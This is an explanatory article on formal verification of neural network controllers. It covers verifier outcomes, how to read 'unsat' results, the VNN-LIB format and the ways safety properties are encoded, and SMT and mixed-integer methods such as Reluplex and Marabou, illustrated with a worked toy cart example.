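# Formal verification of neural network controllers: what each method can prove, and why results vary between runs

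## What does it mean to verify a neural network controller?

A neural network controller is a neural network that controls a physical system. It takes in the system's current state, such as a drone's position and speed, and outputs a command to an actuator, which changes how the system moves next. Researchers have trained such controllers for cars, aircraft and small drones, often by having the network imitate a conventional controller that already works. A network can learn to handle a system whose physics is hard to model, but nobody can tell from the network's weights what it will do in a situation that never came up in training.

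Verifying a neural network controller means proving mathematically that the system it controls stays safe from every starting state in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many states, so a proof has to cover them all at once. Finding one starting state in the set from which the system becomes unsafe disproves the safety claim.

### The network, the plant and the loop

Most verification work deals with feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through a fixed sequence of layers and never flow back. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as

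z_i = σ(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i).

Layer i takes the list of numbers z_(i−1) from the previous layer, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W_i, adds a list of constants b_i (the biases), and applies an activation function σ to each result. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification starts once they are fixed.

The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. For a given input, each neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero, and as long as that on-off pattern stays the same, the network computes a single linear formula plus a constant. But there can be a very large number of patterns. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and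 colleagues, 2022) states that the exact set of outputs for a network with v neurons can consist of 2^v pieces in the worst case. For 100 neurons, a modest size for a controller, that is about 10^30 pieces.

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and they describe it by an equation for how its state changes. In discrete time the equation is x_(t+1) = f(x_t, u_t), where x_t is the state at step t and u_t the command. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, substitute the controller u_t = π(x_t) into this equation and get

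x_(t+1) = f(x_t, π(x_t)).

This is the closed loop: the state determines the command, and the command helps determine the next state, which goes back into the network.

Real plants change continuously, so their equations usually give a rate of change, ẋ = f(x, u). A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between, which is called sample-and-hold. The plant keeps moving between samples, so a safety proof has to cover those intervals as well as the sampling instants.

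### A loop small enough to solve by hand

Take a plant whose state is a single number x, say a cart's distance from its target, with negative values to the left. The command u is a velocity, and the controller holds it for half a second. The state at the next reading, written x', is then

x' = x + 0.5u.

The controller is a network with two hidden neurons and no biases:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

The cart may start anywhere in [−1, 1]. If x is zero or positive, the first term is zero and the second is x, so u = −x. If x is negative, the first term is −x and the second is zero, so again u = −x. The network therefore computes a linear function. Substituting gives x' = x − 0.5x = 0.5x. The true next state therefore lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the cart reaches both ends of that interval, from x = −1 and x = 1.

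Now consider three claims about the next state:

- |x'| ≤ 0.6, which is true with room to spare;
- |x'| ≤ 0.4, which is false;
- |x'| ≤ 0.499, which is false, but only just.

All three are easy to settle once you know that u = −x. A verifier starts from the weights, so it has to establish the cancellation, or something close enough to it, by computation.

The first claim depends on the controller holding each command constant between samples. If the controller updated its command continuously, the cart would follow ẋ = −x, and from a start at 1 it would reach only e^(−0.5), about 0.607, after half a second, so the claim would be false. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which compares four closed-loop tools, notes that one of them, immrax, supports only continuous feedback and so interprets every benchmark without the sample-and-hold. Its proofs therefore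 concern a different system from the one the other tools analyse.

### Starting states, unsafe states and time

A closed-loop safety problem includes a network and a plant. The definition in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) also includes a set of initial states, a set of states to avoid, a set of goal states and a number of time steps. The avoid property requires that no trajectory from the initial set enters the avoid set within those steps. The reach property requires that every trajectory gets to the goal set at some point. The safe set is everything outside the avoid set. For the cart and the first claim, the initial set is [−1, 1], the safe set is [−0.6, 0.6] and the horizon is one step.

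The adaptive cruise control benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe has the same elements at a more realistic size. One car follows another, which suddenly brakes. A network of five layers with 20 neurons each sets the rear car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The rear car starts at a position between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2, and the front car at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2. For the next five seconds, the gap must never fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed. At the start, the gap is between 79 and 100 and the required distance is about 52, so every run begins safely. Verifying the controller means proving that 50 successive commands from the network keep the gap at or above the required distance for every combination of starting positions and speeds in those ranges.

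Many verification problems do not include the plant. In the general form that Liu and colleagues state, if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. This is called an open-loop property. For example, the cart's controller satisfies the open-loop property that for every x in [−1, 1], the command u lies in [−1, 1]. This property does not determine where the cart goes. If the plant were twenty times as responsive, with x' = x + 10u, the same network would move the cart from 1 to −9, and the property would still hold.

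### Testing and proof

An alternative to proof is to simulate the controller from chosen starting states and look for problems. Akinwande and colleagues observe that industry uses this approach widely because it scales well to large systems, but that it cannot give a formal guarantee.

The claim |x'| ≤ 0.4 fails whenever |x| is above 0.8, which is a fifth of all starting states, so ten random tests will find a failure about nine times in ten. The claim |x'| ≤ 0.499 fails only when |x| is above 0.998, which is one starting state in 500. A hundred random tests will miss those states about 82 percent of the time, and a thousand will miss them roughly one time in seven. No finite number of random tests can prove the claim |x'| ≤ 0.6.

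A sensible tester would try the endpoints first, and testing x = 1 exposes both false claims. This works because the toy system is one-dimensional and its worst cases are at the endpoints. In a loop with several state variables and a nonlinear plant, the worst starting state can be anywhere.

Falsification is the deliberate search for a failure. A concrete starting state or input for which the property fails is called a counterexample. Several tools combine falsification with proof. Sasaki and colleagues describe how CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, does this. It first simulates random runs. If one of them breaks the specification, CORA checks that run again with rigorous set-based methods; otherwise, it attempts the proof. The second check is useful because a simulation of a continuous plant is an approximation, and a small numerical error could produce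 a violation that would not occur under the exact equations.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verifier returns one of three results. "Verified" means it has proved the property for every state or input in the given set. "Falsified" means it has found a counterexample. "Unknown" means it did neither, because it ran out of time or memory or its method was too coarse to decide.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in the class of problems it accepts. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. A verifier that is complete for ReLU networks may not support other activation functions. Settling a question may also take far longer than anyone will wait, so in practice complete tools return "unknown" too.

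Most of the unknowns that are not timeouts come from over-approximation. An over-approximation is a set that contains the true set of outputs or states and usually more. Tools compute over-approximations because, as Kochdumper and colleagues point out, the exact reachable set (all the states the closed loop can be in at a given time) can't be computed for nonlinear systems in general.

Suppose a tool computes that the cart's next state x' lies in [−0.7, 0.7]. This bound is correct but loose. It doesn't prove |x'| ≤ 0.6, because the interval extends past 0.6, even though no real starting state leads there. It doesn't prove |x'| ≤ 0.4 either, and that claim is false, because some starting states do lead past 0.4. The tool can't distinguish these cases from the interval alone, so it should return "unknown" for both. A tighter bound of [−0.55, 0.55] would prove the first claim but leave the second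 undecided. To refute the second, the tool would need an actual starting state that violates it, such as x = 1.

So an "unknown" result reflects the tool and its settings, and is not evidence that the controller is either safe or unsafe. The usual remedies are to allow more time, use a tighter method, or split the starting set into smaller parts and analyze each one separately. Closed loops need these remedies more often than isolated networks do because the network's outputs influence its later inputs, so looseness at one step compounds at the next (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control*).

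Papers use labels such as "violated" differently, which can mislead a reader who compares results. Liu and colleagues allow for incomplete solvers that return "violated" when only the over-approximation leaves the permitted set, and they warn that the property may still hold. The stricter usage requires a counterexample that can be checked by running it through the network.

### Why "unsat" is good news

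Many verifiers take their problems as satisfiability queries, in which the verifier must determine whether any input meets every condition in a list. The answer is "sat" (satisfiable), normally with an input that meets the conditions, or "unsat" (unsatisfiable). Newcomers regularly read these answers the wrong way round, because the query describes a violation of the property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) states the convention that a specification defines a counterexample, so "unsat" means that the property holds.

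For the claim |x'| ≤ 0.6 the query asks for an x such that

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,
- u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) and x' = x + 0.5u,
- x' > 0.6 or x' < −0.6.

No such x exists, so the correct answer is "unsat" and the cart is safe. The other two claims need only a different number in the last line.

| Claim | Status | Correct answer to the query | Starting states that violate the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x'\| ≤ 0.6 | true | unsat | none |
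| \|x'\| ≤ 0.4 | false | sat | \|x\| > 0.8, a fifth of the set |
| \|x'\| ≤ 0.499 | barely false | sat | \|x\| > 0.998, one in 500 |

A satisfiability query can only test whether something exists. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which gives a precise meaning to the standard file format for such queries, defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all its conditions true. Safety is a claim about all inputs, so the user queries for an input that violates the desired property, and the property holds if there is none. Entering the property itself, |x'| ≤ 0.4, would return "sat" because x = 0 meets it, which shows only that at least one starting state behaves well.

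The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the user mistypes the starting set as 1 ≤ x ≤ −1, no number qualifies, so the query is unsatisfiable whatever the controller does. The tool then correctly reports a proof, but the proof covers no starting states.

Even a well-formed query concerns a mathematical model of the controller. Roy and colleagues stress that many solvers treat networks as functions on the real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every operation. A solver that is sound for the real-valued model can therefore be unsound for the deployed network. The new version of the format lets users declare a query as real-valued, which explicitly accepts this gap.

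### Three families of tools, two competitions

The tools fall into three broad families. Satisfiability solvers such as Marabou translate the network and the violation into logical constraints and search, case by case, for an input that meets them all. Dedicated network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN compute guaranteed bounds on the network's output and split the problem into smaller ones where the bounds are too loose. Reachability tools such as CORA propagate a set of states through the controller and the plant, one control period at a time.

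These categories overlap. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that computes bounds of the second kind at every stage of its search. CROWN-Reach, one of the closed-loop tools in the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, extends α,β-CROWN with a separate analysis of the plant.

Two annual competitions track progress. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared tools on properties of networks alone since 2020. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the competition's seventh edition for July 2026 in Lisbon. ARCH-COMP, a self-described "friendly competition", is attached to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Its category for closed loops with neural network controllers had four tools and 12 benchmarks in 2026.

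The division suits the organisers better than it suits an engineer with a controller to check. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) used one tool from each community, Marabou and CORA, for a small drone modelled on a gliding seed. They wanted to prove that, after some initial period, the drone would stay close to its intended path for as long as it flew. Neither tool could check this directly, because Marabou does not accept differential equations and CORA does not handle unlimited time.

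## Which safety properties can be written down?

"The controller is safe" can mean very different things, and the property that Kessler and colleagues wanted for their drone is only one of them. A safety property may concern a single command from the network, a whole flight, or the difference between two flights. The kinds of property below are roughly in order of difficulty. Researchers have found ways to encode several of them in a file format that cannot express them directly.

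### A box of inputs and a range of outputs

The easiest kind of property gives every input an interval and requires the outputs to satisfy a linear inequality:

if l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i for every input i, then c·f(x) ≤ d.

The intervals together form a box. The constants in c weight the outputs, so the inequality can limit one output or compare several.

The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement for its very large lookup table. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then gives a score to each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lowest score wins. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower:

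if distance ≥ a, own speed ≥ b and other speed ≤ c, then y_clear ≤ d.

Another property forbids the advice "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is straight ahead. An input in the box violates this property if y_clear is no higher than any of the other four scores, so four linear inequalities must all hold. The competition benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe contains ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit.

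None of these 186 problems models how aircraft move, so a network could pass them all and still give a series of instructions that are individually acceptable but end in a collision.

A tool receives such a problem as two files: the network in ONNX, the standard format for trained networks, and the description of a violation in VNN-LIB. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, X0, X1 and so on stand for the input values, Y0, Y1 and so on stand for the output values, and the file joins inequalities with "and" and "or". This version assumes a single network with one input array and one output array. It also never had an official grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers implemented incompatible variants as a result.

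### Properties that tie inputs and outputs together

A box cannot express "the gap is too short for this speed". In the cruise control benchmark, the required gap grows with the rear car's speed v, and an engineer might want to prove that the network never accelerates when the actual gap D is shorter:

if D ≤ 10 + 1.4v, then f(x) ≤ 0.

The condition cuts a slanted slice out of the input box. It is linear only because the benchmark fixes the time gap at 1.4 seconds. The time gap is itself a network input, and if it could vary, the condition would contain a product of two inputs. The gliding drone needed linear relations like this one, and Kessler and colleagues warn that not every tool in VNN-COMP can handle them.

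Sometimes the limit on the output depends on the input. The cart from the previous section is an example. Its next position is x + 0.5f(x), so the claim that it ends up within 0.6 of the target is

|x + 0.5f(x)| ≤ 0.6,

which mentions both x and f(x).

The VNN-COMP benchmark LinearizeNN has the same difficulty. It uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates the images from the aircraft's position and heading error, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings, so the combined network has only four inputs. The benchmark's creators, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, had approximated this network by a set of linear models. They wanted to check that in each model's region the network stays within a fixed margin of the model:

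A·x + b + U_lb ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U_ub.

Both limits depend on x. To work around what they describe as a limitation of VNN-LIB, they added a skip connection, which carries the inputs unchanged past the other layers to the output, and then a linear layer to form each model's equation. If that layer computes z = f(x) − A·x − b, the property becomes U_lb ≤ z ≤ U_ub, a range with constant limits. For the cart, the extra layer would compute z = x + 0.5f(x), and the property would be |z| ≤ 0.6.

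A skip connection can also handle the slanted slice by letting the network output D − 10 − 1.4v alongside the acceleration. A violation is then a point in an ordinary input box where this new output is at most zero and the acceleration is positive.

### Properties that compare two runs of the network

If two traffic situations differ only in the gap, a sensible cruise controller should not accelerate less in the one with the longer gap. This property is called monotonicity:

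if D ≤ D̃ and all other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x̃).

A counterexample is a pair of inputs, and neither input is wrong by itself. Lipschitz bounds also compare pairs. They limit how sharply the command can change between nearby states, which matters when a sensor is noisy:

|f(x) − f(x̃)| ≤ L·‖x − x̃‖.

For the cart, f(x) = −x, so the bound holds with L = 1 and fails with L = 0.9 for any two different positions. How hard the property is to state depends on the choice of distance. If ‖x − x̃‖ means the largest difference in any one input, a violation can be written using only linear inequalities, which require f(x) − f(x̃) to exceed both L(x_i − x̃_i) and L(x̃_i − x_i) for every i. Ordinary Euclidean distance adds squared terms.

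The comparison is easier when one of the two inputs, x̃, is fixed in advance, because f(x̃) is then a known number and "the command changes by at most δ within a distance ε of x̃" is a box-to-range property again. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace, on networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last, states monotonicity in this local form. Such a proof covers only the neighbourhood of the chosen point.

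When both inputs are free, the usual workaround is to merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file with twice as many inputs. Roy and colleagues object that the solver can no longer apply what it derives about one copy to the other, and that the file it verifies is not the file that will run on the device. The second objection also applies to LinearizeNN's extra layers.

### Avoiding and reaching within a time limit

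Once the plant enters the problem, the property concerns trajectories. With X_0 the set of starting states, A the states to avoid and G the goal, the two basic forms are

- avoid: for every x(0) in X_0 and every t in [0, T], x(t) is not in A;
- reach: for every x(0) in X_0 there is a t in [0, T] such that x(t) is in G.

The closed-loop benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues list are mostly variations on these. The state of a rotating rigid body, which has six variables, must stay outside a box for 3 seconds. A unicycle-like car must reach a small box around the origin within 10 seconds. A pendulum's angle is unconstrained for the first half second and must stay between 0 and 1 for the next half second. A robot must avoid a square obstacle for 6 seconds and be in its goal region at the end.

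The reach property allows different starting states to reach the goal at different times. A tool can prove the property by finding one moment when the whole reachable set is inside the goal, but this is a stronger condition than the property requires. If the system only passes through the goal and different starting states reach it at different times, there may be no such moment, in which case the test will fail even though the controller satisfies the property.

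VNN-LIB has no notion of time. A user can get around this by unrolling the loop: one copy of the controller per control period, with the plant's equation between the copies. Two steps of the cart give

x' = x + 0.5f(x), x'' = x' + 0.5f(x').

Five seconds of cruise control would take 50 copies. The unrolled model of the cart is exact because the cart moves at constant velocity between readings, but most plants don't. Sasaki and colleagues create discrete-time versions of their benchmarks using the forward Euler method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. A proof for the discrete-time version does not cover what the continuous plant does between steps.

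### Curved safe sets

One of the 12 closed-loop benchmarks has a safety condition with curved boundaries. A spacecraft approaching another must slow down as it gets closer, and for 40 seconds it has to satisfy

√(v_x² + v_y²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(s_x² + s_y²),

where s is its position relative to the other craft, v its velocity, and n = 0.001027. Squaring twice removes the roots. With q = v_x² + v_y² − 0.04 − 4n²(s_x² + s_y²), the spacecraft is too fast exactly when q > 0 and q² > 0.64n²(s_x² + s_y²). VNN-LIB allows multiplication, so it can state this condition for a single moment. Few solvers would accept it, since most of them take only linear conditions.

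No tool has solved this benchmark. The results from Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear condition, which they blame, is only part of the reason. JuliaReach, a reachability tool written in Julia, proves the property when the range of starting velocities is half as wide. In the full problem, the spacecraft may start at a distance of 99 with a speed of 0.396. The speed limit at that distance is 0.403, so an over-approximation that is 2 percent too large exceeds it.

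VNN-LIB cannot express sines or cosines. In the VNN-COMP benchmark ml4acopf, a network predicts how to run a power grid's generators for a given demand, and the property is that the prediction violates the grid's physical limits by no more than a tolerance. Calculating the violations requires trigonometric functions, so the benchmark builds the calculation into the network as a second part that outputs the size of each violation. The property then becomes an upper limit on those outputs.

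This workaround can accommodate almost any formula, but the combined network contains sigmoid, quadratic and trigonometric functions, so tools that handle only ReLU networks cannot process it. In 2025 the benchmark was in the competition's extended track, which holds the benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted to include in the regular track. Any mistake in the added part of the network also makes the property wrong, and the verifier cannot detect it.

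### Safety without a time limit

The strongest safety property has no time horizon. It requires x(t) to be in the safe set for every x(0) in X_0 and every t ≥ 0. Stability also requires the state to settle at a target, as the cart does by halving its distance to the target at every step. Unrolling can't prove either property, because it would need infinitely many copies of the network.

A toy example shows how a network property without any time in it can still carry such a proof. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, consider a car in a crosswind on a straight road. The wind shifts by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The car must never leave the road, which extends 3 metres to either side of the centre line. From the latest reading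 s_1 and the previous one s_0, the network computes a change of velocity c. The authors require of it that

if |s_1| ≤ 3.25 and |s_0| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2s_1 − s_0| < 1.25.

The numbers follow from the car's motion. Let p_0 and p_1 be the true positions at the two readings. Without a new command or a change of wind, the car would repeat its last movement and arrive at 2p_1 − p_0. The command adds c and the wind adds at most 1. Because of sensor errors, 2s_1 − s_0 can differ from 2p_1 − p_0 by at most 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre. The next reading is again within 3.25 metres, so the same argument applies to every later step.

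The part of this proof that concerns the network is a linear relation between its inputs and output, which a solver can check. The rest is an argument about the car that holds for any controller with that property. It was carried out in theorem provers, which check each step of a proof written by a person. A VNN-COMP benchmark similarly expresses stability as a network query, by requiring a function of the state to decrease along every run.

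### Metres and normalised inputs

Networks learn best when their inputs have similar, small ranges, so engineers rescale them. In the car example as Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, present it, the network does not receive metres. A reading s between −4 and 4 metres becomes x = (s + 4)/8, a number between 0 and 1. The condition |s| ≤ 3.25 turns into 0.09375 ≤ x ≤ 0.90625. Writing y for the network's output and x_1 and x_0 for the rescaled readings, a violation of the output condition is

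y + 16x_1 − 8x_0 ≥ 5.25 or y + 16x_1 − 8x_0 ≤ 2.75.

An engineer who knows the car well would not recognise the safety property in these numbers. If somebody forgot the conversion and entered −3.25 and 3.25 as the input range, the solver would examine positions from 30 metres on one side of the road to 22 metres on the other. This mismatch between physical quantities and network inputs is called the embedding gap, and it affects outputs too. In TORA, a closed-loop benchmark about steadying a cart on a spring, the command to the plant is the network's output minus 10 for the first of the three controllers, and 11 times the output for the other two.

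Vehicle is a language for closing this gap. The user writes the property in metres, together with the rescaling function, and the compiler generates the queries for Marabou. The car example needs two queries, one for each side of the limit. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres. The compiler can also turn the same text into a penalty for training and a statement for a theorem prover, so the user doesn't have to write the property three times and keep the versions consistent. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file with the result, and the proof fails if someone later retrains the network.

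Vehicle does not add to the properties that can be proved. Marabou accepts linear conditions and searches for one input that meets them all. If the user multiplies two variables, or writes a property of the form "for every x there is a y", Vehicle's compiler returns an error that identifies which part of the specification caused it.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version of the format on 14 December 2025. It has a formal grammar, and an assertion can combine inputs and outputs freely. The cart's query fits in a few lines (the line with the version number is missing here):

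```
(declare-network cart
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output U real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (or (> (+ X[0] (* 0.5 U[0])) 0.6)
            (< (+ X[0] (* 0.5 U[0])) -0.6)))
```

The last assertion mentions X and U together, so the format no longer requires a skip connection. A query can also declare several networks. The keyword `equal-to` marks two of them as the same network, which lets a user state monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds and lets the solver reuse bounds it has already computed. The keyword `isomorphic-to` lets a user compare networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a controller before and after retraining. Assertions can also refer to hidden layers.

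The grammar would even allow a short unrolled loop, with an equation that sets the input of the network's second copy to x + 0.5u. A solver may not accept such a query, because the standard lets developers declare which features their tool supports so that they can adopt the new format without implementing all of it.

Some properties remain impossible to write down. The language's only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication, so ml4acopf would still need its extra layers. It also cannot express differential equations or require that a condition hold "for every t". Roy and colleagues mention a proposal to add derivatives of networks in a later version.

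### Closed-loop properties in plain text

Reachability tools can check properties that involve time, but they have no common language for writing them down. Sasaki and colleagues report that the closed-loop competition still specifies its benchmarks in a plain text file, with the plant's equations supplied as, for example, MATLAB functions. They would like a standard similar to VNN-LIB for specifying the starting set and the type of property.

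Their own report shows why. The drone benchmark requires the controller to "stabilize the attitude x3" to a region between 0.94 and 1.06 and remain there, with a horizon of 5 seconds. But x3 is the altitude, and the requirement gives no deadline for reaching that region. For the rotating body, the report first requires the system to stay out of the unsafe box, then states that the aim is to show that this requirement is violated. The report lists the property as verified for three tools. For the fourth, immrax, the results table marks it as falsified, while the accompanying paragraph reports a proof. A formal specification would not prevent every such error, but it would let a program check that all four tools had read the same property.

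In the table below, "direct" means typical tools in the family accept the property as written. "Workaround" means the user first has to change the network, the plant or the property.

| Property | Satisfiability solvers | Dedicated network verifiers | Reachability tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input box to output range | direct | direct | direct |
| Linear relations between inputs and outputs | direct | direct in some tools, otherwise workaround (extra layers) | direct |
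| Comparison of two runs | workaround (merged copies) | workaround (merged copies) | workaround (two copies side by side) |
| Avoiding or reaching within a time limit | workaround (unrolled loop in discrete time) | workaround (unrolled loop in discrete time) | direct |
| Curved safe sets | workaround (linear approximation) | workaround (formula built into the network) | direct in some tools |
| Safety or stability without a time limit | workaround (network property plus a separate proof) | workaround (network property plus a separate proof) | usually not at all |

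## What can satisfiability solvers prove, and what can they not express?

Satisfiability solvers can answer questions about a ReLU network exactly, because the network is equivalent to a formula made of linear equations and either-or choices. The plant is harder to express this way because its motion is rarely linear and every control period adds another copy of the network to the formula.

### Turning a network into a formula

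An SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories) decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. To write a ReLU network as such a formula, give each neuron two variables: p for the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and q for the value that leaves it. The weighted sums are linear equations. The ReLU becomes a choice:

(p ≥ 0 and q = p) or (p ≤ 0 and q = 0).

The neuron is active in the left-hand case and inactive in the right-hand one. For the cart, whose controller has two hidden neurons, the query for |x'| ≤ 0.6 is

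- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,
- p_1 = −x and p_2 = x,
- the either-or choice for (p_1, q_1) and for (p_2, q_2),
- x' = x + 0.5(q_1 − q_2),
- x' > 0.6 or x' < −0.6.

Once both neurons have a fixed case, only linear conditions remain, and linear programming settles those quickly. Two neurons give four combinations:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Possible x | x' | Can \|x'\| exceed 0.6? | Can \|x'\| exceed 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
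| active | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0.5x | no, x would have to be below −1.2 | yes, at x = −0.9 |
| inactive | active | 0 to 1 | 0.5x | no, x would have to be above 1.2 | yes, at x = 0.9 |
| active | active | only 0 | 0 | no | no |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 | no | no |

No combination allows |x'| to exceed 0.6, so the solver returns "unsat" and the claim holds. If the claim is instead |x'| ≤ 0.4, the solver can stop at the first row and return "sat" with the counterexample x = −0.9, which gives x' = −0.45.

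Early general-purpose solvers struggled with the number of combinations in larger networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested four SMT solvers and the commercial optimiser Gurobi on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. With a limit of four hours per query, two SMT solvers answered none, the other two answered two each, and Gurobi answered three. The paper's own solver, also called Reluplex, answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. All eight queries had a solution, so the test measured how well the tools find an input, not how well they prove that none exists.

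General-purpose solvers later did better on smaller networks. Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, tested MathSAT, cvc5, Z3 and Yices on 30 queries about ReLU networks with 16 to 64 hidden neurons. Each solver answered at least 26 within an hour. None of them solved one query, on a network with 48 neurons in two layers. MathSAT and cvc5 solved the corresponding query for a single layer of 64 neurons, but took about 48 minutes.

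### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear conditions. Simplex starts with values that may break some bounds and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex treats ReLUs the same way, so q may temporarily differ from max(0, p) until the solver corrects the mismatch. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after repairing that neuron five times, which is called lazy case splitting.

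The cart shows why a limit on repairs is necessary. Suppose the query is x' ≥ 0.45, which would break the claim |x'| ≤ 0.4. All variables start at zero, so x' is too small. The solver can set x' to 0.45 and raise x to 0.45 to match. This makes p_2 0.45 while q_2 is still zero. Setting q_2 to 0.45 repairs the neuron, but the controller then pushes the cart back, so x has to rise to 0.675 to keep x' at 0.45. That changes p_2 again. Four more repairs take x to 0.788, 0.844, 0.872 and 0.886, and further repairs would bring it closer to 0.9 without reaching it. Reluplex then splits this neuron. In the active case q_2 = p_2 is an ordinary equation, so the solver gets x = 0.9 immediately, without having to split the other neuron.

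Reluplex also tightens the bounds on its variables as it runs. If the bounds show that p can't be negative, the neuron is active and doesn't need to be split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs fixed all the others. They proved for 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks the property that limits the score for "clear of conflict", with about 1.5 million splits in total. Trying every combination would take 2^300 cases for a single network. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours, and the other four networks timed out.

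When two bounds contradict each other, the solver identifies the earlier split that caused the conflict and can undo several splits at once. NeuralSAT, a newer verifier, relies heavily on learning from such conflicts.

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could make its proofs unsound. It monitors the error and resets its equations when the error grows, but Katz and colleagues concede that this does not guarantee soundness. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, can produce a proof certificate for a separate program to check.

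Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but Wu and colleagues have since replaced its repair procedure with DeepSoI, which is now the default. DeepSoI adds up how far each ReLU's output is from its correct value and tries to reduce the total to zero, which gives a solution to the query. If the search stalls, Marabou splits the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total. DeepSoI makes random choices, so run times can vary with the seed. For networks with at most ten inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five, Marabou's parallel mode by default divides the input box among several processors instead of splitting neurons.

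### The mixed-integer encoding

Gurobi and similar optimisers accept linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used this to encode the choice in each ReLU. Suppose that p always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. A variable a, which is either 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is active:

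q ≥ 0, q ≥ p, q ≤ u·a, q ≤ p − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force q = p. If a = 0, the first and third force q = 0. Many versions of this encoding replace both u and −l with a single large number M, which is why it is called "big-M".

These constants have to be large enough. If someone set u to 0.5 for both of the cart's neurons, the inequalities would exclude every starting position more than 0.5 from the target. The solver would then return "unsat" for the false claim that |x'| ≤ 0.4.

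Constants that are too large slow the optimiser down but don't cause errors. The optimiser first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy linear problem that over-approximates the network. With l = −1 and u = 1, the largest x' in this easier problem is 0.5, which proves |x'| ≤ 0.6 without splitting into the cases a = 0 and a = 1. With −1000 and 1000, the largest x' is about 250, so the optimiser has to start splitting.

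On a classifier of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues' method took an average of 3.5 seconds per query when it computed l and u for only the small set of images that each query allows, and 58 seconds when it computed them for all possible images. Big-M is still the most widely used encoding for ReLUs, according to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025). Marabou has a mode that passes the whole problem to Gurobi in this form, because Gurobi does well on some problems where Marabou's own search is slow, and vice versa.

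### Why no encoding avoids the hard cases

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets a list of linear conditions is NP-complete. A correct solution is quick to check, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. A fast algorithm for this problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

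The first half of the proof shows that solutions are quick to check. Sälzer and Lange check a list of which neurons are active instead of the input itself. An input consists of real numbers, and Katz and colleagues had not shown that a reasonable number of digits is always enough to write them down. Given the list, linear programming finds a matching input in polynomial time if there is one. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time whenever the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

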